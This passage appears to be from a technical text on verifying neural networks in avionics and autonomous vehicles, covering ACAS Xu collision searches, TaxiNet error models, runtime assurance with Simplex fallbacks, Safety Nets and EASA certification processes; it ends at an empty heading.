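To find out which encounters really end in a collision, Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards. They also rounded each state before passing it to the networks, as in the grid method described earlier, so running the networks was enough to find every possible advisory. Their method has five steps:

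1. Divide all collision states into about 1.27 million cells by relative position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft are converging in height.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state in that earlier set, and keep the states in which they give the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no states are left, which means that the collision can't happen, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which makes the state a valid start.
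5. From such a start, simulate the encounter forwards with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft don't collide, halve one of the rounding steps and try again.

The simulation in the last step confirms that a collision found in the rounded system also happens with the original networks. Bak and Tran usually found and confirmed a collision within a minute. The collisions can't be due to sensor errors, delayed or ignored advisories, or a turning intruder, because Bak and Tran assumed that none of these occurred. The table shows the four encounters they describe in detail.

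| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happened | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder was in range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear | 309 ft |
| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship was already clear of the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back | 254 ft |
| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft were converging in height, and the networks kept advising a right turn in the last seconds | 499 ft |
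| 111 | 390 | The advice switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision | Under 500 ft |

The second encounter is the most worrying because, from the published starting state, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if the ownship had flown straight. In the fourth, the advice switched just as the direction to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values represent "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

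Random simulation finds few of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal height, drawn evenly from the whole operating range. Each batch contained 17 collisions on average. None of the collisions in these 150 million runs involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft were also converging in height, a batch contained only 0.07 collisions on average.

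The search doesn't show how common these encounters would be in service. A slow drone will seldom meet an aircraft flying at about the speed of sound. Bak and Tran ran only the networks, so their results don't show whether the fault lies in the compression or in the original score table.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This took 3.7 million checks and 32 minutes. The proof applies to an aircraft only if its software rounds the state in the same way. It also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft at top speed can get 2,400 feet closer between checks. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets of states would extend the proof to the time between checks.

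### Replacing the camera with its measured errors

The inputs to the ACAS Xu networks can be calculated from the system's state with simple geometry. When the input is a camera image, no formula gives all the images a real camera might record in a given state. Researchers can avoid this problem by replacing the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each kind of error.

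*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. The system's network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading relative to that line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it. The researchers divided the positions into five zones and the headings into three, then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images. The table shows the results for heading.

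| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers position. At each step, the model of the whole system draws an estimate from these tables, the controller chooses to go straight, left or right, and the aircraft moves to a new zone or heading. This model is a Markov chain, which means that the next state depends only on the current one, with known probabilities. The tool PRISM can calculate the probability that the system reaches an unsafe state within a given number of steps. The size of the network does not affect this calculation, because the model contains only the network's error rates.

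The published model is small enough to follow by hand for a few steps. For an aircraft that starts on the line and points straight ahead, the estimates give a 27% chance that the controller wrongly steers right. If it does, the aircraft is then right of the line and pointing right, and there is a 3.7% chance that the controller steers right again, which turns it too far. The chance of both is about 1%. After three decisions, there is a 1.7% chance that the aircraft has turned too far and a 0.9% chance that it has left the taxiway. These figures are high partly because the model is coarse, so a single wrong turn moves the aircraft by a whole zone.

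The calculation is exact, but the error rates in it are measurements. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are representative and that conditions don't change. In their model, errors at different steps are also independent, although glare on a camera can last for many images. If the cause of the first wrong turn always caused the second as well, the chance of both would be 27% instead of 1%.

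The zero in the table is also an estimate. TaxiNet never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, but by the binomial bound, the true rate could be as high as 0.2% at 99% confidence. The researchers allowed for limited data by calculating confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but they left out errors that had never occurred, and the calculation became too slow after a few steps.

### Contracts between components

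Engineers can also ask how accurate the network has to be for the rest of the system to be safe. They express the answer as an assume-guarantee contract. *ScenicProver* (2025) defines such a contract as an assumption and a guarantee, and a run of the system satisfies it if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. Airbus uses the same idea when it gives a C function a precondition and a postcondition. To prove that a whole system is safe, engineers show that the controller and vehicle are safe if the network satisfies some assumption, then show that the network satisfies it.

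Suppose the car that corrects half of its offset relies on a camera network whose estimate of x is wrong by e. The new offset is x − (x + e)/2, which equals (x − e)/2. If x and e are both between −1 and 1, so is the new offset. A car that starts within 1 metre of the centre of the lane therefore stays within 1 metre of it, as long as the network's error never exceeds 1 metre. The proof needs no information about the network's weights or the images.

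*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives such assumptions automatically for TaxiNet. The algorithm starts with a model of the controller and aircraft in which the estimates can take any value. It then works backwards from the unsafe states and rules out only the estimates that would lead to them. The result is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, so it requires no more accuracy than necessary.

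For example, suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres right of the line and points more than about 12 degrees to the right. The network may wrongly report that the aircraft is near the centre if it recognises the heading, or that the heading is straight if it recognises the position. Either error is acceptable because the controller still turns left. Boeing is using such conditions to help write requirements for the network, and testers can check them on individual labelled images.

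The second half of the argument is that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible to prove, and suggest checking the assumption during operation with a runtime monitor. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it needs a stricter assumption that refers only to the network's estimates. The probability that TaxiNet violates this stricter assumption at some point approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. After a violation, the proof no longer guarantees safety, but an accident doesn't necessarily follow.

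The weakest assumption is not based on how the actual network behaves. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) contrasts it with a perception contract, which researchers build from data about the network in use. For each state, the contract gives a set meant to contain all the network's estimates. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), researchers have built such contracts for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. Those proofs depend on the contract also holding for images that were not in the data.

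### When the error rate changes

Suppose tests of the lane-keeping network show that its error exceeds 1 metre in one decision out of 10,000. Engineers can then claim only that the car stays within 1 metre of the centre until the first large error. At one decision a second, the network makes 3,600 decisions in an hour. The probability of at least one large error in that hour is at most the sum of the probabilities for each decision, or 3,600 × 0.0001 = 0.36. This bound holds even if errors come in clusters.

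The safety argument now depends on the measured rate. If fog raises that rate to one in 1,000, the limit becomes 3.6, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The proof about the controller and the car is still correct, but it no longer supports the claim about risk. The sum is a cautious limit because one large error may do no harm. A model like the one for TaxiNet gives a more realistic figure, but it needs more measured rates.

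Doubling a single error rate can nearly double the risk. Suppose that in poor light TaxiNet mistakes a right heading for a left one 21.4% of the time instead of 10.7%, and recognises it correctly 10.7 percentage points less often. The chance of turning too far within two decisions then rises from 0.98% to 1.94%. PRISM analyses 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second, so engineers can repeat the calculation with many different rates to find which would make the risk unacceptable.

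Real changes can be much larger than this. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) report in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A single table based on a mixture of both would be wrong in either condition. They therefore measure a separate table for each condition and analyse a journey as a sequence of stretches, such as 20 steps in bright light followed by 10 in the dark. For each stretch, they calculate the probability of failure and the probability of each state in which the next stretch could begin.

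If the first stretch has a 1% chance of failing, and the second has a 5% chance of failing after the first succeeds, the total chance of failure is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or just under 6%. Watson and colleagues also give rules that limit the risk when nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. These rules cover only the conditions that an expert has listed and measured. If the list includes bright and dark conditions but not fog, the analysis gives no limit on the risk in fog.

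## Designs that rely less on the network

The risk calculated for TaxiNet depends directly on the network's error rates, because nothing in the design prevents the aircraft from being steered by a wrong estimate. Engineers can add a simpler controller that takes over before the network's mistakes cause harm. If they have a table of correct answers, they can also store the correct answer for each input the network gets wrong. Either way, the safety argument depends mostly on parts that are easier to verify than the network.

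### Taking control away in time

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Auto GCAS system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) presents this rescue as an example of runtime assurance, which works the same way when a neural network controls the aircraft.

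The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which combines an advanced controller such as a neural network, a fallback controller simple enough to verify, and a runtime monitor that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The fallback controller only has to keep the system safe, for example by stopping a self-driving car.

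The monitor has to switch to the fallback while an accident can still be prevented. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer avoid a crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system within its safety limits from then on. The monitor must switch before the system leaves this set.

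Suppose a network controls a car's speed, the fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and there is an obstacle d metres ahead. At a speed of v metres per second the car needs v²/10 metres to stop, so at 20 metres per second the state is recoverable if d is at least 40. The monitor has to switch slightly earlier, because it checks only every 0.1 seconds and the network may accelerate the car between checks. If the car can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, it could travel 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second before the next check, and would then need 41.2 metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, the monitor should therefore switch if d is below 43.2 metres.

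This calculation assumes nothing about the network except that it cannot make the car exceed its maximum acceleration, so the network can be any size, and developers can retrain it without repeating the proof. The table shows the evidence the design requires.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The fallback keeps the car safe from every recoverable state | Proof from the equations of motion |
| If the monitor doesn't switch, the state will still be recoverable at the next check | Proof from the same equations |
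| Each check finishes on time | A proved limit on running time, and tests on the target processor |
| The car brakes and accelerates within the assumed limits | Tests of the vehicle |
| Sensor errors stay within the assumed limits | Tests in the conditions of the ODD |
| The fallback seldom has to take over | Tests that follow the operational profile |

### Late switches, bad sensors and needless stops

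Missing a single check can cause a collision. For example, the monitor leaves the network in control when the obstacle is 43.3 metres away. If the next check finishes 0.1 seconds late, the car could hit the obstacle at 5.7 metres per second.

Some monitors calculate the reachable states while the car is driving, and switch if these include a collision with an obstacle or another vehicle. This bases the decision on the actual situation, but Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, warn that it is hard to guarantee the calculation will always finish in time on a small processor. They instead prove in advance which regions are recoverable under different conditions, such as how sharply the path bends. During operation, the monitor combines the regions that apply. In their robot experiments,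 a decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than 10% of the control period. The slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average, so the average is a poor guide to missed deadlines, and the measured maximum doesn't prove that no decision could take longer.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the fallback in advance, so the fallback can itself be a network. The monitor checks the fallback's planned commands as the system runs, and if a new plan fails, the system can follow an earlier plan that passed. In one case study, networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s despite occasionally giving unsafe commands.

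The monitor also needs the obstacle's position. If it gets this from the same camera network that has just missed a pedestrian, it won't intervene. A separate sensor such as radar helps, provided it doesn't fail in the same conditions. Engineers can allow for small errors by adding a margin. If the sensor may overestimate the distance by 2 metres, the monitor should switch at 45.2 metres instead of 43.2.

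The proof also fails if the car doesn't behave as the equations describe. On a wet road where it brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, the car in the example could hit the obstacle at 9 metres per second, even if the monitor switches as designed. Engineers could assume much weaker braking, say 2.5 metres per second squared, but the monitor would then switch 84 metres from the obstacle. On a dry road, most of these switches would be needless, and a car that keeps braking hard for no visible reason may be hit from behind. Jäger and colleagues reduce needless switches by proving larger recoverable regions and by providing several fallback controllers to choose from.

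In the traditional design, the fallback stays in control once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the network when it is safe, and retrains the network after a fallback. The condition for returning control should be stricter than the condition for switching to the fallback, such as a distance of 60 metres in the braking example. Otherwise the two controllers may alternate rapidly near the threshold.

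Some systems have no adequate fallback. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. In the head-on ACAS Xu encounter from the previous section, even an immediate strong turn was too late, so no monitor with the same sensor range could have prevented the collision.

### Checking a neural certificate during operation

In the braking example, the function d − v²/10 shows whether a state is recoverable. Its value is negative if the car has passed the obstacle, and it stays constant while the fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared. A car that starts braking when the value is zero or more therefore never passes the obstacle. Engineers call such a function a barrier function or a safety certificate, different from the proof certificates that some verifiers produce.

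For more complicated systems, a suitable formula is hard to find, so researchers train a second network to act as the certificate. This network can also be wrong, so someone has to prove that its value is negative in every unsafe state and that the system can't cross from positive to negative values. Proving this for the whole state space may take too long.

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, instead check the certificate during operation, and only where the system might soon go. At each step, their monitor works as follows:

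1. It calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time, using known limits on the controller's commands.
2. If the region contains no unsafe states, the system carries on.
3. Otherwise, the monitor looks for the boundary where the certificate's value is zero. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so the monitor can check each piece of the boundary by solving linear inequalities. It then moves on to neighbouring pieces within the region.
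4. If a piece fails the check, the monitor gives a warning and can trigger the fallback.

Henzinger and colleagues proved that this monitor warns early enough if every check finishes before the next one is due and the monitor looks ahead by at least the time the fallback needs plus two checking intervals. With a check every 0.1 seconds and a fallback that needs 5 seconds, the monitor must look at least 5.2 seconds ahead.

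They tested the method on a simulated satellite approaching another. A conventional verifier took 50 seconds to prove a certificate network with two layers of eight neurons, but reached no answer within two hours on one with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor found violations of the larger certificate during the simulation. Its checks averaged less than 16 milliseconds, and the control interval was 100 milliseconds. But the proof requires every check to be on time, and the researchers acknowledge that checks may take longer near the certificate's boundary, where a delay is most dangerous.

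The number of warnings depends heavily on how far ahead the monitor looks. For a certificate that the conventional verifier had already refuted, the monitor warned in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite might go, not necessarily that the satellite is in danger. If every warning triggered the fallback, the 20-second setting would interrupt more than half the runs, while the 4-second setting might leave the fallback too little time.

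### Storing the answers a network gets wrong

A collision avoidance network that replaces a score table can be protected with a Safety Net, in which a small table stores the correct advisory for every situation where the network is wrong or has not been proved correct. The program checks this table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry.

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes the earlier version, built for ACAS Xu. The inputs were divided into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points of the score table. A box passes if every advisory the network could give inside it is one the table gives at a corner. DeepPoly, a tool based on bound propagation, checked all the boxes in about 15 minutes. Two solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then spent two to three days on the boxes DeepPoly left undecided. Any box that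 still failed went into the Safety Net.

This proof covers every point in each box, including those between the corners. In about 87% of boxes, all corners have the same advisory, so the network must give that advisory throughout the box. In the others, any of the corner advisories counts as correct anywhere in the box. The proof covers only 304,000 boxes, because the researchers fixed the speeds of both aircraft and assumed no vertical separation. Varying the speeds would give about 37 billion boxes, which would take centuries to check at the same pace on the same computer. The researchers argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case, but the proof doesn't cover the exceptions.

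In their 2026 study at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Christensen and colleagues took a simpler approach for HCAS and VCAS. They ran each network at every grid point and stored the right advisory wherever the network was wrong. The table shows the results, with sizes in MiB (about 1.05 million bytes). For comparison, the last row gives the size of a plain lookup table that stores one advisory per byte.

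| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | 3 × 100 | 5 × 100 |
| Size of all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
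| Plain table of advisories | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues trained networks with two to seven hidden layers and 25 to 200 neurons per layer to find these designs. Three to five layers of about 50 to 100 neurons each worked best. ReLU did better than two newer neuron functions, perhaps because the advisories change abruptly from one region to the next. Training the networks to choose the right advisory without reproducing the scores also helped. For smaller networks, this reduced the typical number of corrections at least tenfold.

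The Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS each take more memory than a plain table of advisories, which is also correct at every grid point without any network. Christensen and colleagues instead compare them with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X would need, which makes the HCAS Safety Net about 860 times smaller and the VCAS one 18 times smaller. But HCAS and VCAS are simplified systems with much smaller tables, and a Safety Net keeps only the advisories, not the scores, so the fair comparison is with a table of advisories.

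The VCAS total is large mainly because each correction takes about 280 bytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB. That is smaller than the plain table, although storing two advisories per byte would shrink the table to 17.4 MiB. For HCAS, the networks alone are larger than the plain table. Safety Nets may still save memory in a full-scale system. The full ACAS Xu specification has roughly 1.2 billion states for each combination that HCAS handles with one network, so even one byte per state would exceed the 512 MB of a recent flight management computer. Nobody has yet built a Safety Net on that scale.

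### What "100% correct" covers

Christensen and colleagues describe their Safety Nets as 100% correct across the discretised ODD, which is true in the sense that the output matches the score table at every grid point. Testing every possible input amounts to a proof, as with the rounded inputs described earlier. EASA asks developers to limit how much worse a network may perform on new data, but no input on the grid is new because all of them have been tested.

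The result applies to the program and processor that ran the check. Different hardware may round differently, but repeating the check is quick. At the speed Christensen and colleagues measured on an ordinary processor, running VCAS at all 36.5 million points would take about half an hour.

Between grid points, the program rounds each input to the nearest grid value. In HCAS the grid directions are 9 degrees apart, so the rounded direction can be wrong by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 13,000 feet away, this can move its assumed position sideways by about 1,000 feet, twice the horizontal distance that defines a near mid-air collision. Rounding can also create danger by making an intruder seem farther away than it is. The program treats an intruder at 6,100 feet as if it were at 7,000. The original systems interpolate between scores at neighbouring grid points, so they may choose a different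 advisory. Christensen and colleagues leave the continuous case to future work.

Advice that matches the table can still be unsafe. The ACAS Xu table itself allowed some near mid-air collisions in simulation, and a Safety Net built from it would reproduce the table's mistakes at every grid point.

Most learned components have no such table, and a complete one for camera images would be impossibly large. Developers can store corrections for the images they have tested, but the camera will almost never record exactly the same image again. For a pedestrian detector, the remaining option is runtime assurance, which works only if another sensor detects the people the network misses early enough for the car to stop.

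## Tests and proofs across the development lifecycle

Developers train many networks before they install one, and they often train more after it enters service, so they have to decide when to run each test and proof and which results still apply when the network changes. In aviation, they also have to agree with the authorities on what evidence is enough.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side leads down from system requirements to code, and the right side leads up from unit tests to tests of the whole system. EASA's process for learned components adds another V, making the diagram a W. In the first V, developers start from the requirements, collect data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they turn the model into a program, then verify the program and the system around it. Because they have already verified the trained model,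 a fault that appears only in the second V probably comes from the conversion or the integration.

According to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), the W-shaped process came from Daedalean, a company that develops machine learning for avionics. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studied and flight-tested Daedalean's camera-based landing guidance for small aircraft, partly to find out whether the process could support the FAA's certification policy.

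Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that what EASA calls learning assurance requires developers to show with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on new and disturbed inputs. EASA sets objectives but leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer. The table shows how tests and proofs can fit into the development stages.

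| Stage | Tests | Proofs | Record | What sends the work back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and ODD | Simulation and expert review | Requirements don't conflict; the system is safe if the network meets them | Requirements, ODD, contracts | A conflict, or an unsafe state that the contracts allow |
| Data | Relabelling a sample; comparison with operational records | Complete checks of ranges, counts and duplicates | Data sets, their origin and known gaps | Missing conditions or wrong labels |
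| Training | Comparison of versions on separate data | Trial proofs on promising versions | Settings, software versions, weights | Accuracy below target |
| Verification of the trained model | Independent test set; attacks | Properties over stated input sets | Failure-rate bounds, proofs, counterexamples, undecided regions | A relevant counterexample, or too many failures |
| Implementation | Back-to-back tests on the target | Limits on rounding error and running time | The program and every conversion step | Differences beyond the tolerance |
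| Integration | Simulation; flight or road tests | Closed-loop safety; fallback and monitor | Results and assumptions for the whole system | An unsafe state, or a false assumption |
| Operation | Counts of errors and alarms | Runtime checks of the current state | Logs and incident reports | Rising error rates, or conditions outside the ODD |

In practice, developers repeat the early stages many times. Christensen and colleagues describe this as a recurring problem, because aviation standards call for finished documents at the end of each phase. The table also omits how much evidence is enough. A 2024 NASA survey of evidence for learned components, including formal methods, left open how much a given assurance level requires.

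### Requirements, data and training

Some mistakes in requirements are easiest to find before anyone trains a network. For example, a component might estimate how many more hours a bearing will last. One requirement might be that the estimate is at least 500 hours whenever vibration is low, and another that it is at most 100 hours whenever the bearing is hot. No network can meet both for a hot bearing with low vibration. If engineers write the conditions as ranges of numbers, a solver can look for such conflicts the same way it looks for counterexamples.

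Before training the network, engineers can also prove that the rest of the system is safe if the network meets its contract. For example, they can prove that a car stays in its lane as long as the camera network's error never exceeds 1 metre. If the proof fails, they can tighten the contract or change the controller without having wasted any training.

A data set is a finite list, so a program can check some statements about it completely. It can confirm that every record lies within the ODD, that each combination of conditions has a minimum number of examples, and that no bearing appears in both the training and test data. The last check matters because readings taken a minute apart from the same bearing are almost identical, so a network that has memorised one will do well on the other.

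These checks prove facts about the data set, but they don't show whether it matches the flights it is supposed to represent. To assess that, developers compare the data with operational records and have people relabel a random sample. If a condition is missing, developers can collect more data or narrow the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude it.

Nobody can prove in advance that training will produce a good network, so developers train several versions and compare them on a separate part of the data. Machine learning engineers call this part validation data, although it is not used to check the specification. EASA expects a record that links the raw data, each training run and the delivered weights, so that investigators can trace a later anomaly to its cause. Developers can also attempt a few trial proofs at this stage. If the verifier leaves most of the input space undecided, they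 can retrain the network to keep its bounds tight before starting a full test campaign.

### ForMuLA and the life of a bearing

Collins Aerospace and EASA applied formal methods to a trained network in a joint project, Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), and published their report in April 2023. The network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment from a sequence of sensor readings. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground, so a wrong estimate has no immediate effect on a flight, but an overestimate could leave a worn bearing in service.

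The engineers first had to turn requirements into mathematics. Stability means that a small change in the readings causes only a small change in the estimate. Let x⁰ be a set of readings from the test data and f the network. If some of the readings change by at most δ and the others stay the same, the new estimate must satisfy

|f(x) − f(x⁰)| ≤ ε.

A verifier searches within these limits for an x where f(x) is above f(x⁰) + ε or below f(x⁰) − ε. Both conditions are linear, so existing tools accept them.

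Monotonicity properties restrict the direction in which the estimate can change. For example, if a sequence of readings shows more wear, the estimate must not rise. A third type of property requires the estimate to be in an expected range whenever the readings are in given ranges. Ladner and colleagues describe the competition version of this problem, in which the first type of check changes 2 to 16 readings by 5% to 40%, and monotonic shifts are between 5% and 20%.

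Cofer's slides, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), use "stability" for small disturbances around training data and "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the ODD. But the competition uses "robustness" for small disturbances, so developers should check the formula before claiming that a proof meets an objective.

In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) used abstract interpretation to try to prove a property and simulation to search for counterexamples. If neither succeeds, the case stays undecided.

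EASA concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for several of its certification objectives, including those on stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The project also used statistical methods to check data quality. EASA recommended no particular tool and identified scalability as the main problem, though that problem has since become much smaller for this network. Collins released the models and properties, which Kirov and Rollini describe in *Benchmark* (2024), and several tools settled all 62 checks in the 2026 competition.

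Coverage is a more serious limitation. Stability should hold for all readings, but Kirov and colleagues proved only local properties around points in the test data. They left for later work the calculation of how well these points represent the whole input space. Each local check holds most of the readings fixed, so even thousands of checks cover only thin slices of that space.

Sampling can partly fill this gap. If the points are a random sample of the readings the network will process in use, each local check is like one test, and the binomial bound applies. If the verifier proves stability around all 1,000 independently sampled points, developers can claim with 99% confidence that the network is stable around at least 99.5% of the readings it will meet. This is a stronger claim than 1,000 ordinary tests could support, because each successful check covers infinitely many disturbances. But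 if the points come from only 20 bearings, and stability holds for either all or none of the readings from each bearing, developers can claim with the same confidence only that the network is stable for at least 79% of bearings.

At this stage, verification may prove a property in one situation and find a counterexample in another. Cofer's slides describe an analysis of a Boeing collision avoidance network with the verifier Marabou. The ownship always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it did not always turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which the slides class as unintended behaviour. After a result like this, developers should retrain the network, or revisit the requirements if the encounter can't occur.

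### Generalisation and the MLEAP project

EASA also asks for a quantifiable limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data. A textbook method takes into account how many different networks training could have produced. Let N be that number, n the number of independent examples, and a the acceptable chance of being wrong. The true failure rate exceeds the measured one by no more than t, for all N networks at once, if

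n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/a)) / 2t².

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights and biases. If each takes 32 bits, training could in principle produce N = 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ networks, so ln N is about 288,000. A margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence then requires 1.44 billion training examples. If developers instead test the finished network on new data, N is 1, ln N is 0, and 23,000 examples are enough. Statisticians have tighter formulas for training data, but a separate test set is usually simpler and easier to defend. For networks with a few numerical inputs, a formal error bound like Clavière's could meet the same objective without relying on a sample.

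Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis studied such questions in Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a two-year research project managed by EASA. The final report (EASA, 2024) covers how well data represent operation, how to guarantee generalisation, and how to assess robustness. The three partners also proposed a practical development sequence that follows the W-shaped process.

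An interim report from EASA lists the project's three use cases: one network transcribes air traffic control speech, another uses ACAS Xu to avoid collisions between drones, and a third inspects aircraft for maintenance. No single method can serve all of aviation, because only the collision avoidance network has a score table that can serve as its specification.

### From the trained model to service

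Once the trained model has passed, developers convert it into the program for the aircraft or car and run back-to-back tests to compare the two. Under the draft aviation standard for machine learning, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers can't establish that the implementation still matches the trained model by checking each piece of software and hardware separately. They have to join the pieces and compare the result with the model, because each piece may be correct on its own while the combination, for example, rescales an input twice.

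Integration tests should include failures of the network as well as normal operation. The flight demonstration in Cofer's slides combined a neural network planner with a backup planner and a monitor. The scenarios included a moving weather cell, an intentionally defective network and various encounters with another aircraft. Engineers learn little about a monitor that is never triggered, so planting a fault is an efficient test.

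In service, developers can compare actual error rates with the rates they predicted. Suppose the tests supported a claim of at most one badly wrong bearing estimate per 1,000 flights. After 2,000 flights, developers should expect no more than two on average. If the claim is correct and the errors are independent, the chance of eight or more is about 1 in 900, so eight errors would be a strong reason to revisit the earlier stages. The cause could be a new type of bearing, a sensor that drifts or a route in a hotter climate.

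Only errors that somebody detects can be counted. A bearing's true condition becomes known later, when a mechanic removes and inspects it, but a car may drive past a pedestrian its detector missed without recording anything unusual. EASA therefore expects systems to record data for monitoring, safety assessment and accident investigation. For a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested that authorities ask applicants how they will detect declining performance and changes in the data after deployment.

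### What survives retraining

When developers retrain a network, they don't have to repeat the whole W-shaped development process, because some of the evidence doesn't depend on the weights. The table applies only if the task, the operational design domain (ODD) and the layer arrangement stay the same.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Proof that the system is safe if the network meets its contract | Still valid, but developers must show again that the network meets the contract |
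| Test inputs and labels | Still usable, but the old results lapse |
| Failure rates and error tables | Lapse |
| Proved properties of the network | Lapse, though parts of the old proofs may be reusable |
| Closed-loop proofs that follow the network's actual outputs | Lapse |
| Proof that the code computes each layer correctly | Still valid if the code reads the weights as data and they meet its assumptions |
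| Proof of the fallback and monitor | Still valid, but the rate of needless interventions needs new tests |

Reusing a test set weakens the evidence it provides, but the generalisation formula can correct for this. If developers try 20 versions on the same data and keep one that passes, N is 20, and a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence requires 38,000 examples instead of 23,000. The correction is valid only if developers learn nothing from the test except whether each version passed.

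Incremental verification saves time by reusing parts of an old proof. The limiter from the section on proofs, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), never exceeds 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Suppose retraining changes it to

y = ReLU(1.02x) − ReLU(x − 0.49).

The old property is now false because y is 0.51 when x is 1. But if the steering can tolerate 0.55, there are two quick ways to prove that the new network is acceptable.

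One way to reuse the old proof is to calculate how much the outputs of the two networks can differ. The output of the first neuron has changed by at most 0.02 and that of the second by at most 0.01, so y has changed by at most 0.03. The old proof limits y to 0.5, so y can't exceed 0.53 in the new network. The verifier doesn't have to analyse the new network from scratch. In a deep network, however, small differences can grow from layer to layer, so this method works best when the changes to the network are slight.

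The other way is to reuse the old splits. The original proof divided the range of x at 0. With the same division, the new network returns 0 in the left half, and in the right half y is at most 1.02x − (x − 0.49), which is never above 0.51. The verifier still has to compute new bounds, but it doesn't have to choose where to split. This could save a lot of work on a proof like that of ACAS Xu property 1, which has 1.5 million splits. If a region no longer passes, the verifier splits it further and leaves the other regions as they are.

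What developers can reuse from an earlier proof depends on how they retrained the network. If they adjusted the old weights slightly, each neuron probably still has roughly the same function, so splits on neurons remain useful. If they started again from random weights, neuron 17 in the new network may be unrelated to neuron 17 in the old one. Splits on the inputs still make sense, because the inputs mean the same thing as before. In either case, the new proof is sound only if the verifier checks every region with the new weights, including regions that passed last time.

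### What aviation authorities accept in late 2026

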